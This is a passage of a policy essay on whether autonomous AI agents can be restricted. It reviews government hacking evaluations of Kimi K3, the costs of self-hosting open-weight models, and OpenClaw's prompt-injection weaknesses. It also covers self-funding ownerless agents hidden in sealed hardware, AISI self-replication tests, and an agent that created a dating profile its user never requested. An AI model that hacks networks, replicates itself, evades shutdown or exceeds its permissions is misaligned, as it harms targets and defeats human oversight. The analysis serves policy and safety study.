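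The first test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and gets credit for each stage it reaches in building a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did not reach it on any.

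In the second test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking data out of it, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave the model initial access to the network and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
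| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. Reaching step 17 probably takes less than half the effort of the whole attack, since the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains.

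UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the American models' usual filters, so the scores compare only what the models can do. Public versions of the closed models would have blocked some of the same requests, so K3's disadvantage for a person with bad intentions is smaller than the scores suggest.

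The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting set-up limited which tests the evaluators could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench. They didn't convert the result into a lag in months.

### Whether China has caught up

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the debate about open models often becomes a debate about countries. When K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding, according to the testing company Arena. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text, at 40% lower cost. Axios inferred that the eight-month lag CAISI had measured for DeepSeek might have collapsed.

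Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He objected to generalizing from Arena's rankings and pointed out that Moonshot had run its own tests at maximum effort, which usually means using many more tokens than rival models do. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in line with the existing trend for Chinese models.

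Later results mostly support Mowshowitz. K3 ranked third in the world on one Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By then, the developers whose models K3 had come close to matching had released new ones, as had other developers.

Even so, claims of parity have kept recurring. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage of a score is hard to interpret because a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, and that the belief that they are catching up comes more from anxiety about losing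 a race than from the results.

Score gaps can also jump when the tests change. In September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The closed models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that a fixed set of benchmarks is also misleading, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

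The opposite complaint is that the government tests understate open-weight models. AISI concedes that its set-up probably does so slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. K3 uses a lot of tokens, as Mowshowitz notes, so it may have reached the 100-million-token limit in the network attack while it was still making progress. This is plausible, and if so, K3 could complete the attack more often than one time in ten. But that limit applied to the network attack, so it doesn't explain the wide gap on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that K3 trails there because it learned partly from Claude's outputs, in which Anthropic's filters leave little advanced hacking.

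### From months to capability

An eight-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. The research nonprofit METR offers a way to account for this by measuring the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

Suppose the length of the tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every D months, and the best open-weight models trail them by L months. Closed models have gone through L/D doublings since they were at the open models' current level, so they can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2^2, or 4. If the best closed models can do 16-hour tasks, the best open ones can do four-hour tasks.

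Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, its figure of a 4.4-month lag for open-weight models means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, which would put open-weight models at roughly 5 to 7 hours.

The conversion also casts doubt on whether open-weight models have gained ground in hacking. AISI's estimate of their lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks also fell, from 8 months to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

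| Period | Lag | Doubling time | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with AISI's estimate at the time | 6 to 10 months | 8 months | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| 2025, with the later estimate | 6 to 10 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The gap in capability has shrunk by roughly a third if the first estimate was too slow, and not at all if progress sped up after 2025. The later estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, which favours the view that the first was too slow. But the newest closed models have improved faster than even the 4.7-month trend, which would make the gap in 2026 larger than the table shows.

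This measure has several limits:

- The formula assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. Mozilla's own fit has open models doubling every 3.9 months, which would put them ahead in about eleven months if both trends continued. Such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one index to a lag of zero on that date, but doubted the result because the average over 18 separate benchmarks was flat at just under five months. When the day came, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.
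- Completing a task half the time is not the same as doing it reliably. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis cites METR's result for a Kimi K2 model from November 2025, which managed 58-minute tasks half the time but only 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.
- The length depends on the token limit. GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 on hacking tasks when testers repeated its failures with 10 million tokens, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Part of that gain may come simply from having a second try. Even so, an increase of more than three times is larger than most of the gaps in the table, so an open-weight model with a generous budget might outdo a newer closed model with a small one.
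- An agent that can work four times as long isn't four times as dangerous. The harm depends on whether some particular task has come within its reach.

### How long a restriction on closed models lasts

A2 holds if "close" means within a year. All the estimates of the lag fall between three and ten months, and the shorter ones tend to come from public tests or narrow tasks. For agents that must work alone for a long time, a lag of six to eight months is a better guess than three or four.

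If a government stopped closed models from giving the public some new hacking ability but left open-weight models alone, people could get that ability from an open-weight model roughly half a year after a closed model could have offered it. AISI describes this lag as a short window for defenders to prepare.

The actual delay could be longer. These estimates count from the release of closed models, and developers sometimes have stronger models they haven't released. Mowshowitz judged that K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three months earlier. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A restriction might also slow open-weight developers by leaving them fewer outputs from closed models to learn from. Tom's Hardware reported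 in November that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, partly for this reason.

Restricting closed models does not delay access to abilities that open-weight models already have. Because Moonshot has published K3's weights, people can have an agent that sometimes breaks into a small, poorly defended network even if closed models are restricted. Cloutier and colleagues judge that K3 and GLM-5.3 can also do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Further progress by closed models will lengthen the lag but will not make any of these abilities less available.

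## What it takes to run an agent outside a provider's control

Premise A3 is that people can get the rest of what an agent needs, which is the agent software, tools and hardware. The software and basic tools, such as a browser and a command line, are free. Hardware is the expensive part, and its cost depends on how strong the agents have to be and how many run at once.

### Agent software

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025, under the name Warelay. The program runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. If the user grants permission, it can also use their email, calendar and other accounts. Users can extend it with "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks.

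Steinberger released OpenClaw under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the program. By 2 March 2026, it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and people had made 47,700 copies there to work on. Stars work like bookmarks, so they don't measure use. Chinese developers adapted the program to work with DeepSeek's models and Chinese messaging apps, and the technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. If the foundation ever withdrew the program, others could keep developing it from their own copies.

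*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) estimates that someone needs only hours to turn an existing program into an agent that behaves differently, and argues that altered versions will multiply faster than any licensing or certification scheme can track them. Such changes could invalidate the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that an attacker has already used a free, open-source program to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

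An agent running on OpenClaw is usually still under a provider's control, because the program needs a model and most users connect it to one on someone else's servers. It works with closed models such as Claude and GPT as well as open ones such as DeepSeek's. If the agent uses Claude, Anthropic can stop it by closing the user's account. But the user would still have the software, the skills and the agent's memory, and could connect them to a self-hosted model. The agent would then perform worse only to the extent that the new model was worse than Claude.

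OpenClaw's security record is poor, partly because the program needs broad permissions to be useful. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Cisco's security researchers tested one third-party skill and found that it sent the user's data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. One of the project's maintainers warned that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who couldn't use a command line. In March 2026, China restricted its use in state agencies and banks.

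Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made the program easier to install. It still didn't automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer, and it stored passwords unencrypted. Self-hosting an agent therefore removes the provider's control but doesn't necessarily give the owner much control. In February 2026, a student discovered that his agent had set up a dating site profile for him and was screening matches, which he hadn't explicitly asked it to do.

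### Fitting a large model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, the user has to hold all its weights in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes in a 4-bit format, according to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*. Four bits is half a byte, so the weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take ten of them to hold the weights.

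The real requirement is higher because Moonshot left several parts of the model out of the 4-bit compression, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, which takes twelve H200s before allowing any memory for the text that each agent is working on. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and the set-up guide in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) uses two such servers. (vLLM is a free program for running models.) Even then, memory can be short. One user on Hugging Face reported that an early version of the software left room for only about 22,000 tokens of text on H200s, which he called unusable.

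Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total, so K3 fits on a single server, though only "barely" according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short, so running K3 on them requires a second server.

K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are active at a time. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time took up about 70 gigabytes, while an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters took up about 17.

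Someone who can't afford accelerators could keep the weights in slower, cheaper memory. The computer must read at least 52 gigabytes for each token (104 billion weights at half a byte each). At 10 gigabytes per second from a disk, a token takes about five seconds and a 1,000-token step takes almost an hour and a half. A server with enough ordinary memory, reading 500 gigabytes per second, could generate at most ten tokens per second. These read speeds are round assumptions, and keeping the most-used experts in faster memory would speed up generation. Still, the estimates suggest that a person without accelerators can run K3, but only slowly and probably for one agent at a time.

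### Speed, rent and the number of agents

The skills needed to run K3 are fairly widespread. *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how umans.ai, a small company with no agreement with Moonshot, downloaded the weights and had the model running on the day they were released. Its first set-up used 16 B200s and could safely run only two agents at once. A single server with eight B300s handled 16 requests at once, at about 38 tokens per second each. At that speed, a 1,000-token step takes 27 seconds, and a task of 50 such steps takes about 22 minutes, plus the time the agent spends waiting for its tools.

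By late November 2026, renting a B300 cost $10.85 an hour, according to the index in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, a server of eight costs about $87 an hour. Spheron's *How to Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* lists the same server for less, at $53.92 an hour, on "spot" terms, which let the rental company take the machine back at short notice. K3 can also run on older chips if there are enough of them. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour.

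| Hardware | Approximate rent per hour, November 2026 | Result with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | $54 (spot) to $87 | 16 requests at once, 38 tokens per second each |
| 16 B200s | $152 | 32 requests at once, 9 tokens per second each |
| 32 H100s | $64 to $70 (spot) | Runs, including the use of tools |

The B200 speeds come from Lambda, another cloud company. All of these figures come from sellers' own tests, which used different software and workloads, so the table is better for rough estimates than for comparing chips.

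With 16 agents sharing the B300 server, each costs between $3.40 and $5.40 an hour. The server could probably support more than 16, because an agent doesn't need the model while a program runs or a page loads. If each agent spent half its time waiting, the server could support about 32. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a much higher speed, 6,083 tokens per second for each chip. However, that figure appears to include the text the model reads, and an agent's model rereads much of the same text at every step, so the figure can't be converted directly into a number of agents.

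Self-hosting K3 is unlikely to save a small user money. Moonshot charges $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens on its own service. At those prices, the work in umans.ai's 16-request test would have cost about $79 an hour, while renting the server costs $54 to $87 an hour. Someone running only one agent would pay Moonshot about $5 an hour, but would pay the full rent for a server that was mostly idle. They would need a strong reason to avoid the provider, such as secrecy or having had their account closed.

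### Models that fit one graphics card

A smaller model needs much less hardware. With 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes. Hu and Rong give the example of a model this size running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, where no authority that monitors data centres would notice it. In September 2026, the lowest price for renting an RTX 5090 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was 14 cents an hour. Eight B300s at the lowest listed price cost $28 an hour, 200 times as much.

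Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag on real work might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. At AISI's doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can handle, a 6-month lag means small models can handle tasks about 40% as long as frontier models can, and a 12-month lag means about 17%.

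The estimate is more than a year old, and it isn't obvious whether the lag has grown or shrunk since. Methods for making small models capable keep improving, so a given level of ability becomes cheaper to run every year. Happe and colleagues say that autonomous hacking required closed frontier models until recently, but they cite research in which small models performed competitively. But the best open-weight models have grown much faster than the memory of gaming cards, so the strongest one has become harder to run. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, which it beat in the joint hacking tests.

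A3 therefore holds with little qualification for agents roughly a year behind the frontier. For an agent as strong as K3, it holds for companies, governments and well-funded criminals, and for individuals who can spend $50 or more an hour or who don't mind waiting.

### From one agent to thousands

Inference compute limits how many strong agents someone can run at once much more than it limits their ability to run one. At 16 agents per server, running a thousand K3 agents at once would take 63 servers, or about 500 B300 chips, and cost $3,400 to $5,500 an hour. Ten thousand agents would need about 5,000 chips. Better engineering reduces these numbers. When umans.ai used one server to process incoming text and a second to generate the answers, the pair handled 64 requests at once, twice as many per chip. At that rate, a thousand agents would still need around 250 of the newest chips, and therefore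 a data centre or many rented machines.

In 2026, nobody could easily rent that many. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster of accelerators to "trying to buy drugs". Rents for H200s and B200s have more than doubled since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But prices vary widely between sellers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds a median of only $5.45 an hour for the newest generation in November, though that group includes the much cheaper RTX 5090.

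The chip shortage makes it harder to run large numbers of agents, although nobody designed it as a restriction. It raises costs for hospitals as much as for criminals, and it will ease if chipmakers catch up with demand. A deliberate restriction could target large orders, because an order for hundreds of accelerators is hard to hide, unlike a rented gaming card.

Limiting compute does little to stop people from running weak agents. Renting a thousand RTX 5090s at the lowest listed price would cost $138 an hour, though far fewer than a thousand are listed at that price. Each card could also run more than one small agent. Someone who hijacks other people's computers avoids the rental cost, and many home computers can run a small model, though almost none could hold K3. A limit on compute is therefore least useful against crimes that need many agents of modest ability, such as sending personalised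 scam messages.

Limiting computing power also does little to stop an attacker who needs only one success. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and a single server could run all ten at once. Computing power matters most when someone needs many strong agents at the same time, for instance to attack hundreds of organisations before any of them can warn the others.

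### Agents without an owner

So far, someone has chosen to run each agent and could turn it off. Hu and Rong examine agents for which this isn't true. They distinguish two problems. In some cases, nobody can find a person responsible for the agent. In others, the authorities know who set it up, but that person can no longer change or stop it.

Hu and Rong's main example of an agent population that can grow by itself is Spore.fun. Each agent on it issues its own cryptocurrency token, pays for its own computing power, and creates offspring when the total value of its token passes a threshold. The agents run in sealed hardware that hides their activity even from the machine's administrator. Hu and Rong argue that cutting off an owner's funds won't stop an agent that funds itself.

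Agents that no one owns have been compared to Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. It kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison. The comparison is imperfect because Tornado Cash is small enough for every full node on the Ethereum network to keep a copy. A capable language model is far too large for that, so an ownerless agent has to run its model on machines that belong to someone. Sealed hardware prevents the owner from seeing what the agent does, but the owner can still switch the machine off.

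The agent could move before that happened, and Hu and Rong point to markets in which people offer spare computing power to strangers without a conventional contract, but it would still have to pay. One B300 server costs $1,300 to $2,100 a day, while the cheapest gaming card on GPUTable's list of rents costs a few dollars at most. An ownerless agent could reduce the cost of a strong model by buying access from a host, but the host could then cut it off. To be fully independent today, the agent would have to earn or steal a lot of money every day, or use a weak model. Spore.fun's agents also depend on people being willing to buy their tokens.

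An agent that spread without human help would need to copy itself as well as support itself. Moving the files is easy, since K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. An agent running on an open-weight model wouldn't even have to steal the weights, because anyone can download them. Finding another machine large enough to run the copy is harder.

AISI has tested the skills needed for self-replication separately, in simplified settings. In April 2025, it found that models could do many of the tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. In December, it reported that the success rate on such tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

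An agent with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time, although a group of agents would do better if only one had to succeed. The models in AISI's tests are also at least a year old, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do now. Agents' difficulty with identity checks is useful for designing restrictions, because cloud companies and banks can tighten those checks without knowing anything about the model.

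### How many people self-host

If hardware makes self-hosting inconvenient, most people will use a provider, and a government could reach most agents through providers alone. On this view, the few who run their own models matter little. The price comparison for K3 supports the claim that most people will use a provider, since a person with one or two agents saves a lot of money by doing so.

Nobody has good figures on the share of self-hosted use. Happe and colleagues say that neutral statistics on the use of language models are scarce. They cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In May 2026, American companies' models had over 52% of use there and Chinese companies' models had over 35%. But those figures cover only hosted models, so they don't show how many people run their own. Download counts aren't a reliable measure either, because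 one person may download a model many times and another may download it but never run it.

Even if the share is small, the people in it aren't a random sample, because a fraudster whose account has been closed has more reason to self-host than an accountant does. Restrictions on providers would also make the share grow. Hu and Rong argue that the option to move is enough, because an owner can transfer an agent from a cloud company to a private machine once the authorities put pressure on the company. Moving costs little for an agent that already uses a small model. An agent that needs K3 would cost much more to move, and one that needs a closed frontier model can't move without becoming weaker.

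The objection therefore holds for fraud but not for harms that one determined group can cause, because that group will pay for the server.

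## Why firms build, buy and give away more autonomous systems

Premise A4 is that the developers and customers who could limit autonomous AI benefit from not doing so. It covers how much autonomy developers build into their products, how much of that autonomy customers use, and whether developers publish the weights. The incentives differ between these decisions, and some favour restraint.

### Why tools tend to become agents

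In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had used Google Maps as an example of such a "tool AI". The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

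Branwen's first argument is economic. A person who has to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If checking takes up a share p of the total time, removing the check makes the process 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Suppose an AI system needs ten minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person needs ten minutes to check it. Removing the check would double the speed. If a better model needs only one minute, the work takes 11 minutes with the check and one minute without it, so removing the check would make it 11 times as fast. The pressure to drop the check grows as the model improves, even if the check is as useful as before.

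Human review may also become less useful. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which human players may consult chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable example for this argument, because its rules are fixed and a program can practise millions of games. An accountant who reviews an agent's payments may still know things that the agent doesn't.

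Branwen's second argument is that agents are more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to study, when to think for longer and when to look something up. An agent can always decline to act and only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen concedes that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also compares the best possible systems, while firms choose between actual products with different prices and error rates.

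The history of AI since 2016 supports the second argument only in part. Large language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text, which involves no actions. But this made agents easier to build, because a programmer can turn such a model into an agent by putting software around it. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out. A customer can then add the second step back as easily as a programmer can leave it out.

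### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that economic and military competition gives little reason to build one general agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. He reasons that people value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. He adds that no single service needs every ability, and that developers can build a new service when someone wants one.

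Drexler also argues that human oversight need not slow everything down. People can take part in a process, set its goals, or monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Only taking part is likely to cause delays. In engineering design, finding out what the client wants is part of the job, so a system that skipped this to save time would do it worse.

He concedes that speed favours direct AI control in "tactical" tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading. But people usually have time to make strategic decisions themselves, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Branwen is less optimistic about military use. He describes the US Air Force's difficulty in keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and thinks this pressure is slowly leading the overseers to approve decisions without scrutinising them.

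Drexler and Branwen disagree less than they seem to, because they are writing about different kinds of agent. Drexler's services include "stable, task-focused agents". A program that pays a firm's invoices overnight without supervision would be an agent in Branwen's sense and a bounded service in Drexler's. Drexler's argument therefore gives no reason to expect fewer autonomous agents, but it does suggest that firms can limit each agent's purpose and tools without losing much of its value. Requiring a person to approve every step would lose much more of that value, as Branwen's arithmetic shows.

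The strongest objection to Drexler comes from the way developers now build AI. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") argues that his report neglected foundation models, large general models that firms adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task. A model trained only to read invoices can't do much else, but an invoice agent that runs on Claude or Kimi K3 is limited to that task only by its instructions and permissions. Anyone who controls the agent software can widen them in minutes.

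Some customers also want an agent with open-ended goals. Someone who wants money may not care whether an agent makes it by trading, advertising or fraud. Drexler acknowledges that agents built to maximise money present "particularly difficult problems", and expects that people will build general agents "unless actively prevented". He shows that most businesses could manage without such agents, but not that nobody will build them.

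### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few studies of what people let agents do. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

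Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic infers that people stop approving each action and start watching the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits both Branwen's prediction that users will drop approvals and Drexler's point that they can monitor an agent without taking part in every step.

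The comparison doesn't prove that experience made people more permissive, because the heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeded, autumn 2025 | Under 25 minutes |
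| Same measure, early January 2026 | Over 45 minutes |
| Actions on the public service with a person involved in some way | 73% at most |
| Actions on the public service that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that their length depended on users' habits and product design as well as the model's capability. They got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

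The last two rows of the table come from almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes mislabeled actions as having human involvement, so the true percentages are probably lower.

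These figures are limited evidence about agents in general. They cover one provider and leave out self-hosted agents, and nearly half of the actions on the public service were in software engineering, where users can test the work and undo most mistakes. They also don't show whether autonomy brought benefits. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved over the same months, so the staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

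Use has continued to grow. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Someone who uses an agent that much will find it tiresome to approve every action.

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve each action, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the figures partly support it. Many users already choose automatic approval, and some would click without reading if a law made them approve each action. A rule that limits the agent's permissions doesn't depend on the user's attention.

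### What firms report about agents and profits

Individual programmers may like agents even if their employers gain little. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller firms the share stayed at 22%.

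In the survey, 37% of respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, down from 39% the previous year, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. The 37% covers all kinds of AI in firms of every size, whereas the 40% covers agents in large firms, so comparing the two doesn't show that firms are buying unprofitable agents.

The overall figure would barely have moved even if agents had been a great success. Large firms supplied 36% of the 1,719 responses, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, so the increase of 13 percentage points in the share of them scaling agents amounts to less than 5 points of the whole sample. If all of those firms had gone from no effect on profit to some effect, the overall figure would have risen by only that much. Some of them were probably benefiting from AI already, which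 would make the rise even smaller.

The survey also relies on what respondents believe. Eighty percent said that AI had made them more productive, but people can feel more productive without having verified it. A firm can also become more productive without becoming more profitable, if its competitors adopt the same tools and they all cut their prices. A firm that gave up agents would then be worse off, even though no firm had gained much from adopting them.

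Six percent of respondents (92 people) credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. In most business functions, they were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents. This may mean that agents raise profits, or that well-run firms are better at adopting new technology. The group is too small for fine comparisons.

For A4, expected gains matter more than proven ones. Sixty percent of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year, although 20% said that operating costs had limited its use. Such expectations can be wrong. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. If the gains continue to disappoint, restrictions on agents will cost firms less than they now expect, but firms will resist restrictions for as long as they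 hope to profit from agents.

### Why a developer gives away a model

Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense if it brings in more than the developer loses in sales of access to the model. Training may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but this doesn't bear on the decision, because the developer has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to publish.

A developer with few customers loses little by releasing its weights. Moonshot is much less well known outside China than OpenAI or Anthropic, and foreign firms may hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Downloading Kimi K3 lets them try it without trusting Moonshot with their data. Some will later pay for Moonshot's own service, which usually costs a small user less than self-hosting. Moonshot also sold access to K3 for up to 11 days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights.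 However, other hosts, such as umans.ai, can run K3 without Moonshot's agreement and may undercut its prices.

Nvidia has a different reason to publish its Nemotron models. It sells the chips that most AI models run on, so a good free model gives people another reason to buy chips. Suppose a chipmaker has sales of $100 billion a year and keeps half as profit. A free model that raises those sales by 0.1% would add $50 million in profit. Cloud companies have a similar incentive because they rent out computers, which helps explain why Amazon published the best American open-weight model of late 2026.

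Meta earns most of its money from advertising. When it published Llama 3.1 in 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, and that he didn't want the company to depend on a competitor's closed technology. A free model also limits what rivals can charge for a similar one. That hurts OpenAI, which relies on such sales, far more than it hurts Meta. In July 2025, however, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

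A company that rents out computers can also have a reason to keep a model closed. Alibaba, which runs such a business, has published many of its Qwen models, but it kept Qwen3-Max, its strongest model when it came out in September 2025, on its own servers. Publishing a model attracts attention, but customers can then run it on any company's cloud. They can use Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba, so Alibaba keeps the revenue.

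These cases suggest that developers publish their models when they are behind and become more reluctant as they catch up. Few customers will pay much for the fifth-best closed model, but the best or second-best is worth a great deal. A developer also has to pay for its next model, and unless chip sales, advertising, investors or a government cover the cost, it will eventually need revenue from selling access. Premise A2, that published models are close behind the frontier, therefore depends on firms continuing to publish, and their reasons for doing so may weaken.

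When some leading developers stop publishing their models, it helps the case for restriction less than it might seem to. If nine of the ten leading developers stop, people can still download the tenth one's model. And once a leader keeps its models closed, competitors that trail it have more to gain from offering a free alternative.

### A model of the race

Firms may also take risks because they fear losing to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

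A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, a team is just as happy for another team to win safely, while if e is 1, it minds that as much as a disaster.

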